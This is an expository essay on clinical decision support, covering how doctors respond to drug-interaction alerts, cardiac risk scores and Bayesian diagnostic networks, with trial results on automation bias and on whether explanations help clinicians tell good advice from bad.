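If time and effort were the only obstacles, doctors should respond well to advice that appears without their asking. Hospitals now have a great deal of it. When a doctor prescribes a drug that may react badly with another the patient is taking, a rule in the prescribing software interrupts with a warning. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, the screen shows the nature of the interaction, the harm it could cause and, often, a recommendation such as a lower dose. The explanation is brief, but the doctor can see it without opening anything.

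Doctors override up to 90% of these warnings, according to the same paper, which lists low clinical relevance and poor visual design among the causes. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) also cites override rates above 90% for drug alerts, and describes how false alarms make overriding a habit, so that doctors miss important warnings. Suppose only five of every 100 alerts call for a change in treatment. A doctor who dismisses them all unread makes the right decision 95 times, but may miss a dangerous prescription among the other five because he never reads the reason printed in the alert.

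Experience with poor alerts leads doctors to distrust all alerts, even sound ones with clear reasons. The remedy is to send fewer false alarms. Better wording may also help, but only with doctors who still read the alerts.

However, physicians can override an alert and still follow its advice. Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, examined 7,098 interaction alerts from one year at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia. Physicians overrode 6,551 of them, or 92%. The most common reason, given in 33% of overrides, was that they would monitor the patient as recommended, and in another 27% they said they would adjust the dose as recommended. If those answers were honest, physicians rejected the advice outright in at most about 37% of all alerts. Some may have picked whichever answer closed the window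 fastest, and the override records alone don't show how many did.

Override rates also vary too widely to be explained by whether an alert printed a reason. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* (2023), another Saudi study, analysed 46,212 medication alerts, many of which warned about excessive single doses. Physicians overrode only 22% of the alerts in the emergency department, 26% for inpatients and 29% for outpatients.

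Alerts about painkillers give the clearest sign that doctors can be selective. Some people carry gene variants that slow the breakdown of certain non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), a group that includes ibuprofen. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) counted 2,361 alerts for such patients, of which clinicians overrode 882 (37%). They overrode 39% of the alerts for patients who break the drugs down moderately slowly and 30% for those who break them down most slowly and are at greater risk.

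The patient's history made a much larger difference. Clinicians overrode 845 of 1,412 alerts (60%) when the patient had previously taken an NSAID. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 949 alerts for patients who had not, of which clinicians overrode 37 (4%). They apparently reasoned that a patient who had already taken such a drug without trouble could take it again. That may often be sensible, but a past course without harm doesn't guarantee that a longer one or a higher dose will be safe. The override counts don't record which patients later came to harm.

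## Trials of checkable risk scores and later Bayesian networks

Doctors can dismiss an alert without reading the reason printed in it, but to use a paper risk score they have to fill in each finding, and they can see how their answers lead to a probability. If doctors use a tool more, and more wisely, when they can check its reasoning, these scores should have done well.

### The heart disease predictive instrument

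The acute ischemic heart disease predictive instrument estimates the chance that a patient with chest pain or breathlessness has acute cardiac ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The term covers heart attacks and unstable angina. About half of the patients admitted to American coronary care units for suspected ischaemia did not have it, and the developers hoped to reduce that number.

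The instrument uses four facts from the patient's history and three from the electrocardiogram (ECG). Each has a weight, and the weights that apply to a patient are added to a constant to give a total, L:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

A total of −1.45, for example, gives a probability of 0.19. L is the logarithm of the odds, so the sum works much like the table of weights in GLADYS. But the instrument's weights come from logistic regression, which estimates all seven together from the same patients. This adjusts the weights for findings that usually occur together, which largely avoids the double-counting of naive Bayes.

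In 1984 Pozen and colleagues reported a controlled trial with 2,320 patients in the emergency departments of six New England hospitals. When doctors received the probability of acute ischaemia, coronary care admissions of patients without ischaemia fell by 30%, and these patients' share of the units' admissions fell from 44% to 33%. *Applying the Acute Ischemic Heart Disease Predictive Instrument* (Corey and Merenstein, 1987) explains that a research assistant worked out the formula on a programmable calculator and gave the doctor the result.

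An emergency physician was concerned about missed heart attacks. In his letter, *Predictive Instrument to Improve Coronary-Care-Unit Admission Practices* (1984), he noted that the rate of false-negative diagnoses was 2.5% in the control period and 3.3% when doctors had the instrument. A small rise in missed heart attacks could outweigh the benefit of freeing many beds.

### Two patients out of 71

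Corey and Merenstein tested the instrument at St. Margaret Memorial, a 250-bed community hospital in Pittsburgh, to see how it would work without a research team. They put it on a one-page worksheet. A nurse filled in the history, and the doctor read the ECG and looked up the probability in a table at the bottom. Half of the worksheets, in random order, had the same seven questions but no table, so the trial separated the effect of seeing the probability from the effect of filling in a form.

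Over five months, staff enrolled only 58 of 462 eligible patients. In the intermediate care unit, which took lower-risk patients, 71% of the ischaemia diagnoses were wrong with the control worksheet and none with the table, but this comparison involved only 16 patients. In the coronary care unit, 18% were wrong with the worksheet and 45% with the table, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

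Corey and Merenstein then dropped the consent forms and randomisation, left the worksheets in a dispenser, and visited only once a week. A worksheet took 30 to 60 seconds to use. Doctors used one for two of the next 71 eligible patients (2.8%).

Afterwards they interviewed the six doctors who had used the instrument most. Only one thought it took too much time. All six said it gave them no information they did not already have, and none wanted to continue using it. Lack of time is much of the reason doctors did not use slower programs, but it does not explain why these six did not want to continue.

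More than one of the doctors had also noticed that a patient with an old right bundle branch block, a long-standing defect in the heart's electrical wiring, could get the same score as a patient whose ECG showed a heart attack in progress. After seeing this, they lost confidence in all of the instrument's advice, including its estimates for later patients who had no such block. They had recognised bad advice, as the advocates of transparency hoped, but they could have been more selective and ignored the score only in patients with the block.

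The doctors may also have been wrong to think that the instrument told them nothing new. *How did the acute ischemic heart disease predictive instrument reduce unnecessary coronary* (1988) describes a study in which 86 physicians estimated the probability of ischaemia in three cases.

| Case | Physicians' average estimate | Instrument's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 46% | 19% |
| Medium risk | 54% | 58% |
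| High risk | 82% | 78% |

The physicians agreed with the instrument about the medium-risk and high-risk patients but greatly overestimated the low-risk patient's risk. They considered keeping a patient out of coronary care only when their own estimate was between about 10% and 30%. The instrument could therefore change a decision by lowering a physician's estimate for a low-risk patient into that range.

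Corey and Merenstein suggested why doctors might overlook such a benefit. The 30% fall in unnecessary admissions in Pozen's trial meant a different decision for only about one in 16 patients with chest pain. At 30 to 60 seconds per patient, a doctor would spend eight to 16 minutes calculating scores for each changed decision. That is a short time for the benefit, but 15 of the 16 scores would make no difference, and the other would only spare a patient an unnecessary admission, which is not memorable.

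### Printing the probability on the ECG

A later version removed the worksheet. *Use of the acute cardiac ischemia time-insensitive predictive instrument (ACI-TIPI)* (1998) reports a controlled trial with 10,689 patients at ten American hospitals. Some patients' ECGs came with the probability of ischaemia automatically printed on them, and the others came without it. Emergency doctors order an ECG for most patients with chest pain and look at it before deciding where to send them, so they got the probability in time for that decision and without extra work.

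The effect was clearest when unsupervised residents, who are doctors still in training, assessed patients without ischaemia. They sent 56% of these patients home when the ECG showed the probability, compared with 45% when it didn't. Admissions to coronary care fell from 14% to 10%, and admissions to telemetry units, which monitor the heart less intensively, fell from 39% to 31%. Elsewhere, the benefit depended on which kinds of bed a hospital had, and some of the differences could have been due to chance. The trial is also largely reassuring about missed heart attacks, since doctors still admitted 96% of patients with a heart attack or unstable angina to a monitored bed.

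The probability printed automatically, so the trial could not count how often doctors chose to consult it. Showing it to them produced these changes in admissions, which are the evidence that they took notice. The trial did not compare showing the probability alone with showing it alongside the reasons for it.

One possible advantage of the original instrument's simplicity was that doctors could learn it. At a rural hospital with 100 beds, researchers gave residents cards with the instrument's probability charts and took them away in alternate weeks. *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* (1997) reported that the cards made no difference to how often the 89 patients in the trial went to coronary care. The odds of admission there had already fallen to about a sixth of their former level (an odds ratio of 0.165) at least six months earlier, after a talk at a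 departmental conference described the instrument. If half of the patients had gone to coronary care before the talk, about 14% would have gone afterwards.

The residents now chose as accurately as the instrument could at its best, whether or not they consulted it. The study had no comparison group, so something else at the hospital could have caused the change. But the result fits de Dombal's experience with his teaching package, and doctors may sometimes make little use of a simple tool because they have already learned what it can teach them. That explanation seems less likely in Pittsburgh, where doctors said they had never learned anything from the score.

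### Two trials in which estimates changed little

Another group developed a computer protocol for estimating the risk of a heart attack. *A Computer Protocol to Predict Myocardial Infarction in Emergency Department Patients* (1988) concluded that decisions based on the protocol would have been as effective as those of unaided doctors, and less costly. It did not establish whether doctors would do better with the protocol's help.

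Lee, Pearson and Johnson (1995) tested whether such estimates changed care at an urban teaching hospital. In each of six cycles, doctors received risk estimates and recommendations for five weeks and went without them for five weeks. They received the information only in writing, on flowsheets and stickers delivered to the emergency department and, for patients already in hospital, to the ward before each morning's round.

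Among 1,921 patients with chest pain, doctors admitted 52% when they had the estimates and 51% when they did not. In both periods, they sent 10% to coronary care and the average stay was 4.9 days. Care was also the same for low-risk patients, among whom doctors could have saved the most beds. Lee and colleagues concluded that information without direct human contact had not affected how doctors managed their patients.

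Adding human contact to risk estimates was not enough to improve care in SUPPORT, a trial with 4,804 seriously ill patients at five American teaching hospitals. Connors, Dawson and colleagues (1995), in *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients*, randomly assigned groups of physicians, by specialty, to an intervention or to usual care. Physicians in the intervention group received estimates of each patient's chance of being alive on each day up to six months, the likely outcome of resuscitation, and the likely degree of disability after two months. A specially trained nurse also talked repeatedly with the patient, the family and the physician to learn what the patient wanted and encourage them to plan.

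The intervention improved none of its five target outcomes, which included the timing of do-not-resuscitate orders, days spent in intensive care or on a ventilator before death, and patients' pain. In the intervention group, 40% of patients discussed resuscitation with their physician, compared with 37% in the control group.

Poor predictions probably didn't cause the failure. Zhong and Lynn (Lynn was a SUPPORT investigator) describe the survival model as accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities matched how often patients survived. They add that including the physicians' own estimates made it more accurate, so the physicians had useful information that the model lacked. A more plausible explanation is that a survival estimate doesn't determine what to do next, as a chest-pain score can. Somebody still has to raise the subject of dying with the patient, and seeing how the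 computer reached its figure would not make that conversation easier.

### Bayesian networks for asthma and infection

By the 2000s, some hospitals held enough of each patient's record on computer to run a Bayesian network without a doctor typing anything. A network at a children's emergency department used past diagnoses, allergies, medicines and vital signs to find children who were having an asthma attack and should receive the standard treatment. *The soft computing-based approach to investigate allergic diseases*, a review, gives its accuracy as 96%. A neural network reached 95.6% on the same data, so choosing a model whose structure specialists could read did not reduce accuracy.

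Dexheimer and colleagues then tested the system in a three-month randomised trial of 704 children, summarised in *Effectiveness of computerized clinical decision support systems for asthma*. For 358 of them, the computer detected the asthma attack and printed a paper treatment protocol, and the rest received usual care. The time from arrival to the decision to admit or discharge did not differ between the two groups.

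Staff could check the network's conclusion by examining the child, so they had little need to inspect the network itself. That may also be why the network had so little effect, since a doctor who hears a child wheezing already knows what it has detected. The delay may have come from waiting to see whether the treatment worked.

TREAT, a Bayesian network, helped doctors with the harder judgement of which antibiotic to give. Doctors often have to start treating a serious infection before the laboratory has identified the bacterium. A broad-spectrum drug covers more possibilities, but heavy use of such drugs encourages resistance. Paul and colleagues tested TREAT in a cluster-randomised trial, published in 2006, which gave the program to the doctors of randomly chosen groups of patients. *Long-term survival in patients included in a randomized controlled trial of TREAT* (Leibovici, Kariv and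 Paul, 2013) reports that the program significantly raised the share of patients whose first antibiotic was appropriate. Hospital stays became shorter, and doctors used fewer broad-spectrum drugs.

The two changes in prescribing are more convincing together than either alone, because doctors could have covered more infections simply by giving everyone stronger drugs. The trial was too small to show whether TREAT reduced deaths within a month. It compared care with and without the program, so the improvement could have come from doctors studying the program's reasoning or just accepting a sensible suggestion.

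TREAT did reach everyday practice, at least in two Israeli hospitals. Leibovici, Paul and colleagues report in *The impact of a decision support treatment for antibiotic decisions* that it was installed in the medical departments at Beilinson in 2015 and at Rambam in 2017. Leibovici worked at Beilinson and Paul at Rambam. The Leeds program had likewise lasted at Airedale, where one of de Dombal's collaborators worked.

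### Pneumonia in Utah

The largest trial of such a system tested ePNa, a pneumonia tool at Intermountain Healthcare, a hospital group in Utah. It combines a Bayesian network for recognising pneumonia with rules from published treatment guidelines. The tool collects data from the patient's electronic record and recommends whether to treat the patient at home, on a ward or in intensive care, which tests to order and which antibiotics to give.

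*Impact of an Electronic Clinical Decision Support Tool for Emergency Department Patients* (Dean, Jones and colleagues, 2015) compared four emergency departments that had the tool, ePNa, with three that did not. Among patients who had caught pneumonia outside hospital, the odds of dying within 30 days were about half as high where doctors had ePNa (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.99). The estimate was imprecise, and the hospitals were not assigned at random.

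The group then introduced ePNa at 16 more hospitals, in six clusters that started two months apart. *A Pragmatic, Stepped-Wedge, Cluster-controlled Clinical Trial of Real-Time Pneumonia Clinical Decision Support* (Dean, Vines and colleagues, 2022) covered 6,848 patients. Deaths within 30 days fell from 8.6% to 4.8%, and the share of antibiotic prescriptions that followed the guidelines rose from 83.5% to 90.2%. Part of the fall in deaths occurred because patients were younger and less ill after the tool arrived. Given the patients' condition, the researchers would have expected deaths to fall from 7.8% to 6.4%. After they adjusted for such differences, the odds of death were still 38% lower. But the hospitals did not receive ePNa in random order, and unmeasured differences in illness could account for some of the remaining reduction.

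Emergency clinicians used ePNa for 67% of eligible patients. Because it displays the data it has collected, they could spot a wrong oxygen reading, and those who knew the guidelines could judge whether a recommendation followed from them. Neither check requires looking inside the network. The tool also prompted doctors who disagreed to give a reason. *Pneumonia CDS in a Learning Health Care System* (Jones, 2019), an earlier study of ePNa, found that doctors adopted most recommendations. When they rejected one, their reason was often a different diagnosis, something particular about the patient or their own preference.

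Dean and colleagues also worked out what ePNa would have recommended for each patient, whether or not anyone had opened it. The table shows how many patients went home.

| ePNa's recommendation | Sent home before ePNa | Sent home after |
|---|---|---|
| Treat at home | 49.2% | 66.6% |
| Admit to a ward | 15.1% | 24.2% |

Doctors sent more patients home in both groups, which looks partly like a general shift towards treating pneumonia at home. If they had simply followed the tool more closely, the figure in the second row should have fallen. Of the patients who went home despite meeting ePNa's criteria for ward admission, 7.2% died within 30 days, compared with 0.46% of patients for whom ePNa recommended treatment at home.

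Doctors who sent patients home against ePNa's criteria were not necessarily careless. Dean read the notes of 52 of these patients and found that 20 had reportedly refused admission. ePNa also often recommended a ward because of low blood oxygen, and many of those patients went home with an oxygen supply. Clinicians had used ePNa for only ten of the 52, so doctors made most of these decisions without reading its advice.

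### Data entry, timing and local support

Doctors used ePNa for 67% of eligible patients and the Pittsburgh worksheet for 2.8%, although the worksheet was far easier to check. The two tools differed in many ways besides transparency, so it is more informative to compare places or periods where doctors had the same tool.

The worksheet's usage rate was 12.6% while the researchers were regularly present and fell to 2.8% when they stepped back, even though there was less paperwork by then. Use of ePNa was 69% in the larger hospitals and 36% in the small rural ones. One reason, according to *Decision Support Tool Boosts Outcomes for ED Patients with Pneumonia*, is that family doctors in small hospitals often see a patient in the emergency department and then treat the same patient on the ward, but ePNa ended with a set of orders designed for emergency physicians. In both comparisons, use differed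 greatly even though doctors had the same reasoning available to them.

Intermountain also worked hard to get ePNa used. Clinicians helped develop it, a local champion at each site taught colleagues how to use it, and the researchers regularly reviewed its use and reported back. A pilot at two emergency departments in Tennessee's Vanderbilt Health system, registered as *Pilot Deployment of ePNa Into Epic EHR* with 6,917 participants, takes the tool outside the organisation that built it. Few such tools get that far; in a 2026 review, *AI-based clinical decision support systems for antibiotic therapy in common adult infections*, only three of the ten studies reported that clinicians had used the system to treat real patients.

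Automatic data entry puts advice in front of a doctor but doesn't ensure that anything changes, as in the asthma trial. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, another review from 2026, describes a trial in which hospitals switched on visible warnings of septic shock in random order. Patients received the early treatment in 39.0% of cases with the warnings and 38.9% without them. The same review describes a system in which a high risk score triggered a meeting between nurse and physician. Researchers compared patients just above and just below the triggering score and found that the meeting reduced escalations of care by about ten percentage points.

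A large American trial gave doctors explicit risk estimates, as Lee's stickers did, but showed them as doctors ordered antibiotics and added this kind of human follow-up. In *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia* (2024), doctors at 29 hospitals saw the patient's estimated risk of a drug-resistant infection and received education and reports on their own prescribing, while 30 hospitals continued with routine measures. The doctors who received the prompts prescribed fewer extended-spectrum antibiotics, and ACP JournalWise, which reviews new research for physicians, notes that their patients stayed in hospital no longer and needed intensive care no more often.

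## Whether doctors told good advice from bad

Most of these trials compared groups of patients, and the average can improve even if some doctors abandoned correct decisions because of a program's advice. Researchers can count how often doctors switched to a correct diagnosis or away from one by recording each doctor's diagnosis before and after the advice.

### Diagnoses gained and lost

Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999), in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, tested two programs on 216 people at three American medical centres, with equal numbers of faculty physicians, senior residents and fourth-year medical students. After training, each person worked through nine difficult cases based on real patients and listed the likely diagnoses, first alone and then with one of the programs.

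Users could inspect a good deal in both programs. ILIAD, a Bayesian program that covered 920 diseases, ranked the possible diagnoses with a probability for each and suggested what to investigate next. Users could also browse its description of any disease. QMR covered 623 diseases, ranked them using five-point scores instead of probabilities, and let users compare two diseases side by side.

The right diagnosis appeared on 39.5% of participants' lists before they consulted a diagnostic system and 45.4% afterwards. Students improved more than residents or faculty. Participants added the right diagnosis in 232 consultations and dropped it in 117, a net gain of 115 correct lists.

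QMR's users improved the quality scores of their diagnosis lists by 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.20 for ILIAD's users. The programs also differed in their medical knowledge and screens, so this doesn't show that QMR's scores are easier to use than ILIAD's probabilities.

Two later experiments used the same design. In *Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses* (2003), Berner, Maisiak and colleagues gave 70 residents QMR and four difficult cases each. In *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), Goddard asked 26 British general practitioners (GPs) to choose prescriptions in 20 written scenarios, with advice from a simulated program.

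| | Right before and after | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after | Wrong before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues (1,935 answers) | 647 | 117 | 232 | 939 |
| Berner and colleagues (272 answers) | 130 | 21 | 20 | 101 |
| Goddard (520 answers) | 235 | 27 | 68 | 190 |

In the 1999 experiment, participants who lacked the right diagnosis gained it 20% of the time, and those who already had it lost it 15% of the time. Because these rates are fairly close, the net gain depended largely on how often participants were wrong at the start. At the same rates, doctors who started out right in 60% of cases would have lost slightly more correct diagnoses than they gained. The residents who used QMR in 2003 were right in about 55% of cases both before and after using it.

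Berner and colleagues pointed out that when a doctor lost a diagnosis, the program may have misled the doctor, or the doctor may have overlooked or misunderstood sound advice. A lost diagnosis therefore doesn't always indicate over-reliance. Neither experiment had a control group that reconsidered each case without the program, so some of the changes may have had nothing to do with it.

Berner and colleagues saved the last QMR screen that residents saw in each case. According to Goddard, the right diagnosis was among the first ten on only 17% of these screens, although a skilled user could have brought it into the top 20 every time. Residents who had already thought of the right diagnosis were more likely to get QMR to display it prominently, presumably because they entered the findings that pointed to it. In the 121 cases where residents had not thought of it, QMR displayed it prominently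 in only eight, and the residents adopted it in seven of those.

### Advice with a known error rate

Goddard set the simulated program to be right in 70% of scenarios. The GPs received 364 pieces of good advice and 156 pieces of bad advice, and their accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%. But 27 of their 95 switches between a right and a wrong answer (28%) were from right to wrong, which is close to the 30% of advice that was bad. Goddard concluded that overall the GPs had told good advice from bad no better than chance.

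The two-by-two table of reliance below uses these counts and assumes that the GPs' first answers were right equally often (50.4%) whether the advice that followed was good or bad. This matters because advice can improve only a wrong first answer and spoil only a right one.

| | Good advice, first answer wrong (about 181) | Bad advice, first answer right (about 79) |
|---|---|---|
| GP's answer changed with the advice | Appropriate reliance: 68 (38%) | Over-reliance: 27 (34%) |
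| GP's answer did not | Disuse: 113 (62%) | Appropriate rejection: 52 (66%) |

The GPs resisted about two thirds of the bad advice, but also almost as large a share of the good advice. Goddard gives a lower rate of over-reliance, 17%, by dividing the 27 answers that GPs changed from right to wrong by all 156 pieces of bad advice. That total includes scenarios in which the GP's first answer was already wrong.

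Distrusting the program did not fully protect GPs from its bad advice. Four GPs said afterwards that they found the program unreliable, but all four had changed some answers after seeing its advice, and two had changed right answers to wrong ones. When Goddard asked what mattered in the design of such programs, the GPs mentioned a rationale seven times and accuracy four times, a result similar to that of the Stanford survey of 1980. The GPs may not have been typical, since only 26 completed the study after more than 3,000 invitations.

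### Confidence as a filter

Doctors could still benefit from advice they cannot judge if they followed it only when unsure of their own opinion. In *Do physicians value decision support?* (Dreiseitl and Binder, 2005), 52 dermatologists each rated how likely the skin lesions in 25 images were to be malignant and decided whether to cut each one out. They then saw a program's rating and recommendation, and could change their minds. When the program disagreed with them, they changed their decision 24% of the time. They were significantly less likely to do so when they had been confident, and the more experienced dermatologists did so slightly less often.

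The 24% figure covers both good and bad advice, so it measures how easily the dermatologists changed their minds, not whether they were right to. They followed advice to leave a lesion alone as readily as advice to remove it, even though leaving a cancer in place is usually far worse than removing a harmless mole. This suggests that they were not weighing the consequences very carefully.

Goddard also found that GPs had been less confident in the answers they later changed. Deciding whether to take advice based on confidence works only if doctors feel unsure in the cases they get wrong. Overconfident doctors, like the juniors in the fracture study that Hasman described, would reject much of the advice that could have corrected them.

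### Computer readings of electrocardiograms

Computerised ECG machines print an interpretation alongside the trace, so a doctor can see all the evidence the computer used. One who reads ECGs well can check the conclusion directly. If inspecting the evidence protects doctors from bad advice, it should do so with ECGs.

In 2003 Tsai and colleagues had 30 internal medicine residents read two equally difficult sets of ECGs, one with a computer's interpretation and one without, and varied which set came with the interpretation (Abimanyi-Ochom, Bohingamu Mudiyanselage and colleagues, 2019, *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*). The residents were more accurate overall with the interpretations, so the benefit of correct ones must have outweighed the harm of wrong ones. Where the computer was wrong, however, the residents were 48% accurate with its interpretation and 57% accurate without it,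 according to Goddard. That difference could be due to chance, but the residents also agreed with the computer's mistakes more often when they were shown them.

An experiment by Hillson and colleagues in 1995 shows why studies of over-reliance need a comparison group. Forty family physicians and general internists diagnosed ten written cases, each with an ECG, and half of the doctors also saw the computer's report. In the three cases where the report was misleading, doctors who saw it made the corresponding mistake in 55 of 63 diagnoses (87%), and doctors who had not seen it made the same mistake in 40 of 57 (70%). The report accounted for about 17 percentage points, and most of the errors arose because the cases were hard for doctors and computer alike.

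Wrong advice can also affect a doctor's treatment decision without changing the diagnosis. In Southern and Arnsten (2009), *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, residents read a single ECG, and some of them also saw an incorrect computer interpretation of it. The two groups read the ECG equally well, so a study that recorded only their readings would have found no harm. But 30% of the residents who saw the computer's mistake recommended revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the others. Among residents who had read the ECG as showing ischaemia, the figures were 54% and 25%. The computer's error may have made them surer of their own reading.

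Doctors caught more of the computer's mistakes in everyday practice, at least for one common diagnosis. In 2004 Bogun and colleagues reviewed 2,298 ECGs that a computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can cause strokes. The label was wrong on 442 ECGs from 382 patients. The doctors who had ordered the tests corrected the error for 290 patients but missed it for 92 (24%). As a result, 39 patients received inappropriate treatment, including anti-clotting drugs, which can cause serious bleeding. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, a 2019 study of Swedish primary care, found false labels in 89 of 988 patients. Doctors failed to correct the label for 36 of these patients (40%), and 12 patients received unnecessary anti-clotting drugs.

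So the American doctors accepted about as much bad advice as doctor B in the earlier example, who accepted 20%. However, both field studies looked only at ECGs that the computer had labelled as abnormal, and their counts of uncorrected labels don't measure how often doctors rejected a correct one. In the American study, specialists also corrected more of the mistakes, which fits the idea that being able to inspect the evidence mainly helps those who know how to read it.

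### A list of reminders for children's doctors

Isabel, a reminder system for paediatricians, compares a doctor's free-text description of a child with written descriptions of diseases and lists those that match. It is neither Bayesian nor rule-based. *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice* (Ramnarayan, Winrow and colleagues, 2006) tested it with junior doctors at four British hospitals, who consulted it about real patients when they were unsure. The trial version showed ten diagnoses grouped by body system, without probabilities or the reading material that Isabel normally provided. The doctors could inspect little beyond the list, but they could check each suggestion against the child they were treating.

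A panel of consultants reviewed 104 of these cases and called a doctor's assessment unsafe if it left out a diagnosis the panel considered essential. Unsafe assessments fell from 47 (45.2%) to 34 (32.7%) after the doctors read Isabel's suggestions. In another five cases, Isabel listed a diagnosis that the doctor had missed, but the doctor ignored it. In the two-by-two table, the 13 fewer unsafe assessments count as appropriate reliance and the five ignored suggestions as disuse.

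No doctor dropped an important diagnosis after reading Isabel's list, or ordered a harmful test or treatment because of it. Avoiding these errors was probably easier than in the experiments with ILIAD and QMR, because a junior doctor could add one of Isabel's suggestions as something to rule out while keeping every earlier idea. The average number of diagnoses under consideration rose from 2.2 to 3.2. Accepting a bad suggestion therefore did little harm. The benefit may also have been modest, since Isabel's suggestions added the child's final diagnosis to the doctor's list in only three of the 104 cases.

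The doctors were not good at recognising when Isabel had helped them. Their ratings of its usefulness correlated only weakly (0.28) with the actual improvement in their diagnoses. The paper discloses that two of the researchers later held shares in the company that sold Isabel, although the panel set its standard without knowing what the doctors had decided.

### Reviews of automation bias

Goddard also published a systematic review of automation bias with Roudsari and Wyatt in 2012. It covered 74 studies, many from aviation, and produced two estimates that are useful as a historical baseline.

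In four studies, clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. Only two of the studies tested diagnostic programs, ILIAD and QMR. In the study that found 11%, physicians looked up answers in electronic resources they chose themselves. Clinicians can evidently abandon right answers without a program advising them, so not all of these changes were automation bias.

The other estimate is that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). In the combined raw counts from four controlled studies, clinicians made the wrong decision 54% of the time when they saw the computer's error and 42% of the time when they didn't. Three of these studies were the ECG experiments by Hillson, Tsai and Southern. In the fourth, nurses checking medication orders missed more mistakes when the orders were computer-generated than when they were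 handwritten. The 26% therefore comes mostly from ECG readings and may not hold for a program that ranks diseases.

More recent evidence suggests the effect can be much larger. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of even very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the later ones.

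Some of the older studies found no automation bias. In 2001 Moberg and colleagues gave three radiologists a program that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The program raised many false alarms, but the radiologists did not raise more of their own. Moberg argued that the program's false marks were easy to dismiss because they mostly fell on areas a human reader would not have suspected. But the radiologists found no more cancers either, although the program detected many when tested alone. They seem to have avoided over-reliance partly by ignoring good advice as well as bad.

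The experiments with clinicians described here show that over-reliance occurs with older systems. They do not show whether explanation causes or cures it, because none of them gave some clinicians an explanation and withheld it from others. Goddard's review says that making users aware of a system's reasoning leads to more appropriate reliance, citing a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues. The participants in that study were students using an automated detector in a visual task, and the review's own summary of the results does not support the claim. Students who learned why the detector might make mistakes trusted it more and relied on it more, and they relied on an inferior detector as readily as on a superior one.

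The review found better support for two other changes. In one experiment, people relied on a system more appropriately when it gave an up-to-date confidence level with each piece of advice instead of one fixed figure. This is encouraging for Bayesian programs if their probabilities are accurate.

The other change was to have users do the reasoning while the computer checked it, much as Miller and Masarie had recommended for doctors. In 1993 Guerlain and colleagues tested this with 32 blood-bank technologists, who identified antibodies in blood samples by ruling out the alternatives. One version of the program could rule out antibodies automatically. The other, the critiquing version, left this to the technologist and displayed a message when its own conclusion differed. On cases the program could handle, technologists misdiagnosed 6% with the automatic version and 12% with the critiquing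 version, a difference that could have been due to chance. On cases it could not handle, they misdiagnosed 76% with the automatic version and 43% with the critiquing version.

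## Experiments that added explanations to Bayesian networks

Since 1992, a few teams have given all participants the same advice from a Bayesian network and explained it to only some of them. The experiments with ILIAD, QMR and electrocardiograms did not make this comparison. Most of the teams recruited students, engineers or members of the public. Two tested how explanations changed clinicians' assessments of patients, and both used only cases in which the computer was right.

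### How INSITE explained ALARM

ALARM was a research prototype that helped anaesthetists interpret their monitors during an operation. Its Bayesian network of 37 variables describing the heart and lungs turned routine monitor readings into probabilities for several emergencies. An anaesthetist surprised by one of these probabilities could not easily tell which readings had produced it. Suermondt and Cooper built INSITE to show which inputs had produced a probability, in ALARM or any other Bayesian network.

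INSITE measured how much a finding mattered by removing it and recomputing the result. In the small network for appendicitis and ectopic pregnancy, for example, a woman with peritonitis and vaginal bleeding has a 0.37 probability of appendicitis, up from 0.20 before any findings. Without the peritonitis, the probability would drop back to 0.20, so that finding supports the increase. Without the bleeding, it would be 0.74, so the bleeding counts against appendicitis.

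INSITE then looked for the chains of arrows that had carried the evidence, and discarded any chain that passed through a variable whose probability had hardly changed. One chain in this example runs from the bleeding through ectopic pregnancy and peritonitis to appendicitis. INSITE highlighted such chains on a drawing of the network and described them in a separate window.

Removing one finding at a time can give a misleading result, for example when either of two findings is enough to establish a diagnosis. Removing one changes nothing while the other remains, so neither seems to matter. INSITE could also remove findings in groups, but this took much more computation. Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues (2020), in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness*, built on INSITE's method and accepted the risk of a misleading result in order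 to produce explanations quickly.

### The 1992 experiment

Suermondt and Cooper tested INSITE with six anaesthesia residents from the Palo Alto VA Hospital and seven fourth-year medical students. Each worked through ten short cases, which gave the patient's history, the operation and nine monitor readings. They wrote down the likely diagnoses and what they would do next, consulted ALARM, and then answered the same questions again. For half of the cases, they could also ask INSITE to explain ALARM's conclusions. This produced 65 case readings with explanations and 65 without. An anaesthetist who had not worked on either program judged which diagnoses were correct.

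| Number of readings in which... | ALARM alone (65) | ALARM with INSITE (65) | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| participant added a new wrong diagnosis | 7 | 1 | 0.03 |
| wrong diagnoses became a larger share of the list | 6 | 0 | 0.01 |
| participant's planned actions became more confident | 19 | 31 | below 0.05 |
| participant rated ALARM's model as inadequate for the case | 14 | 24 | 0.10 |
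| participant rated the advice more than "somewhat helpful" | 35 | 31 | not significant |
| participant rated the presentation better than "clear" | 0 | 8 | 0.01 |

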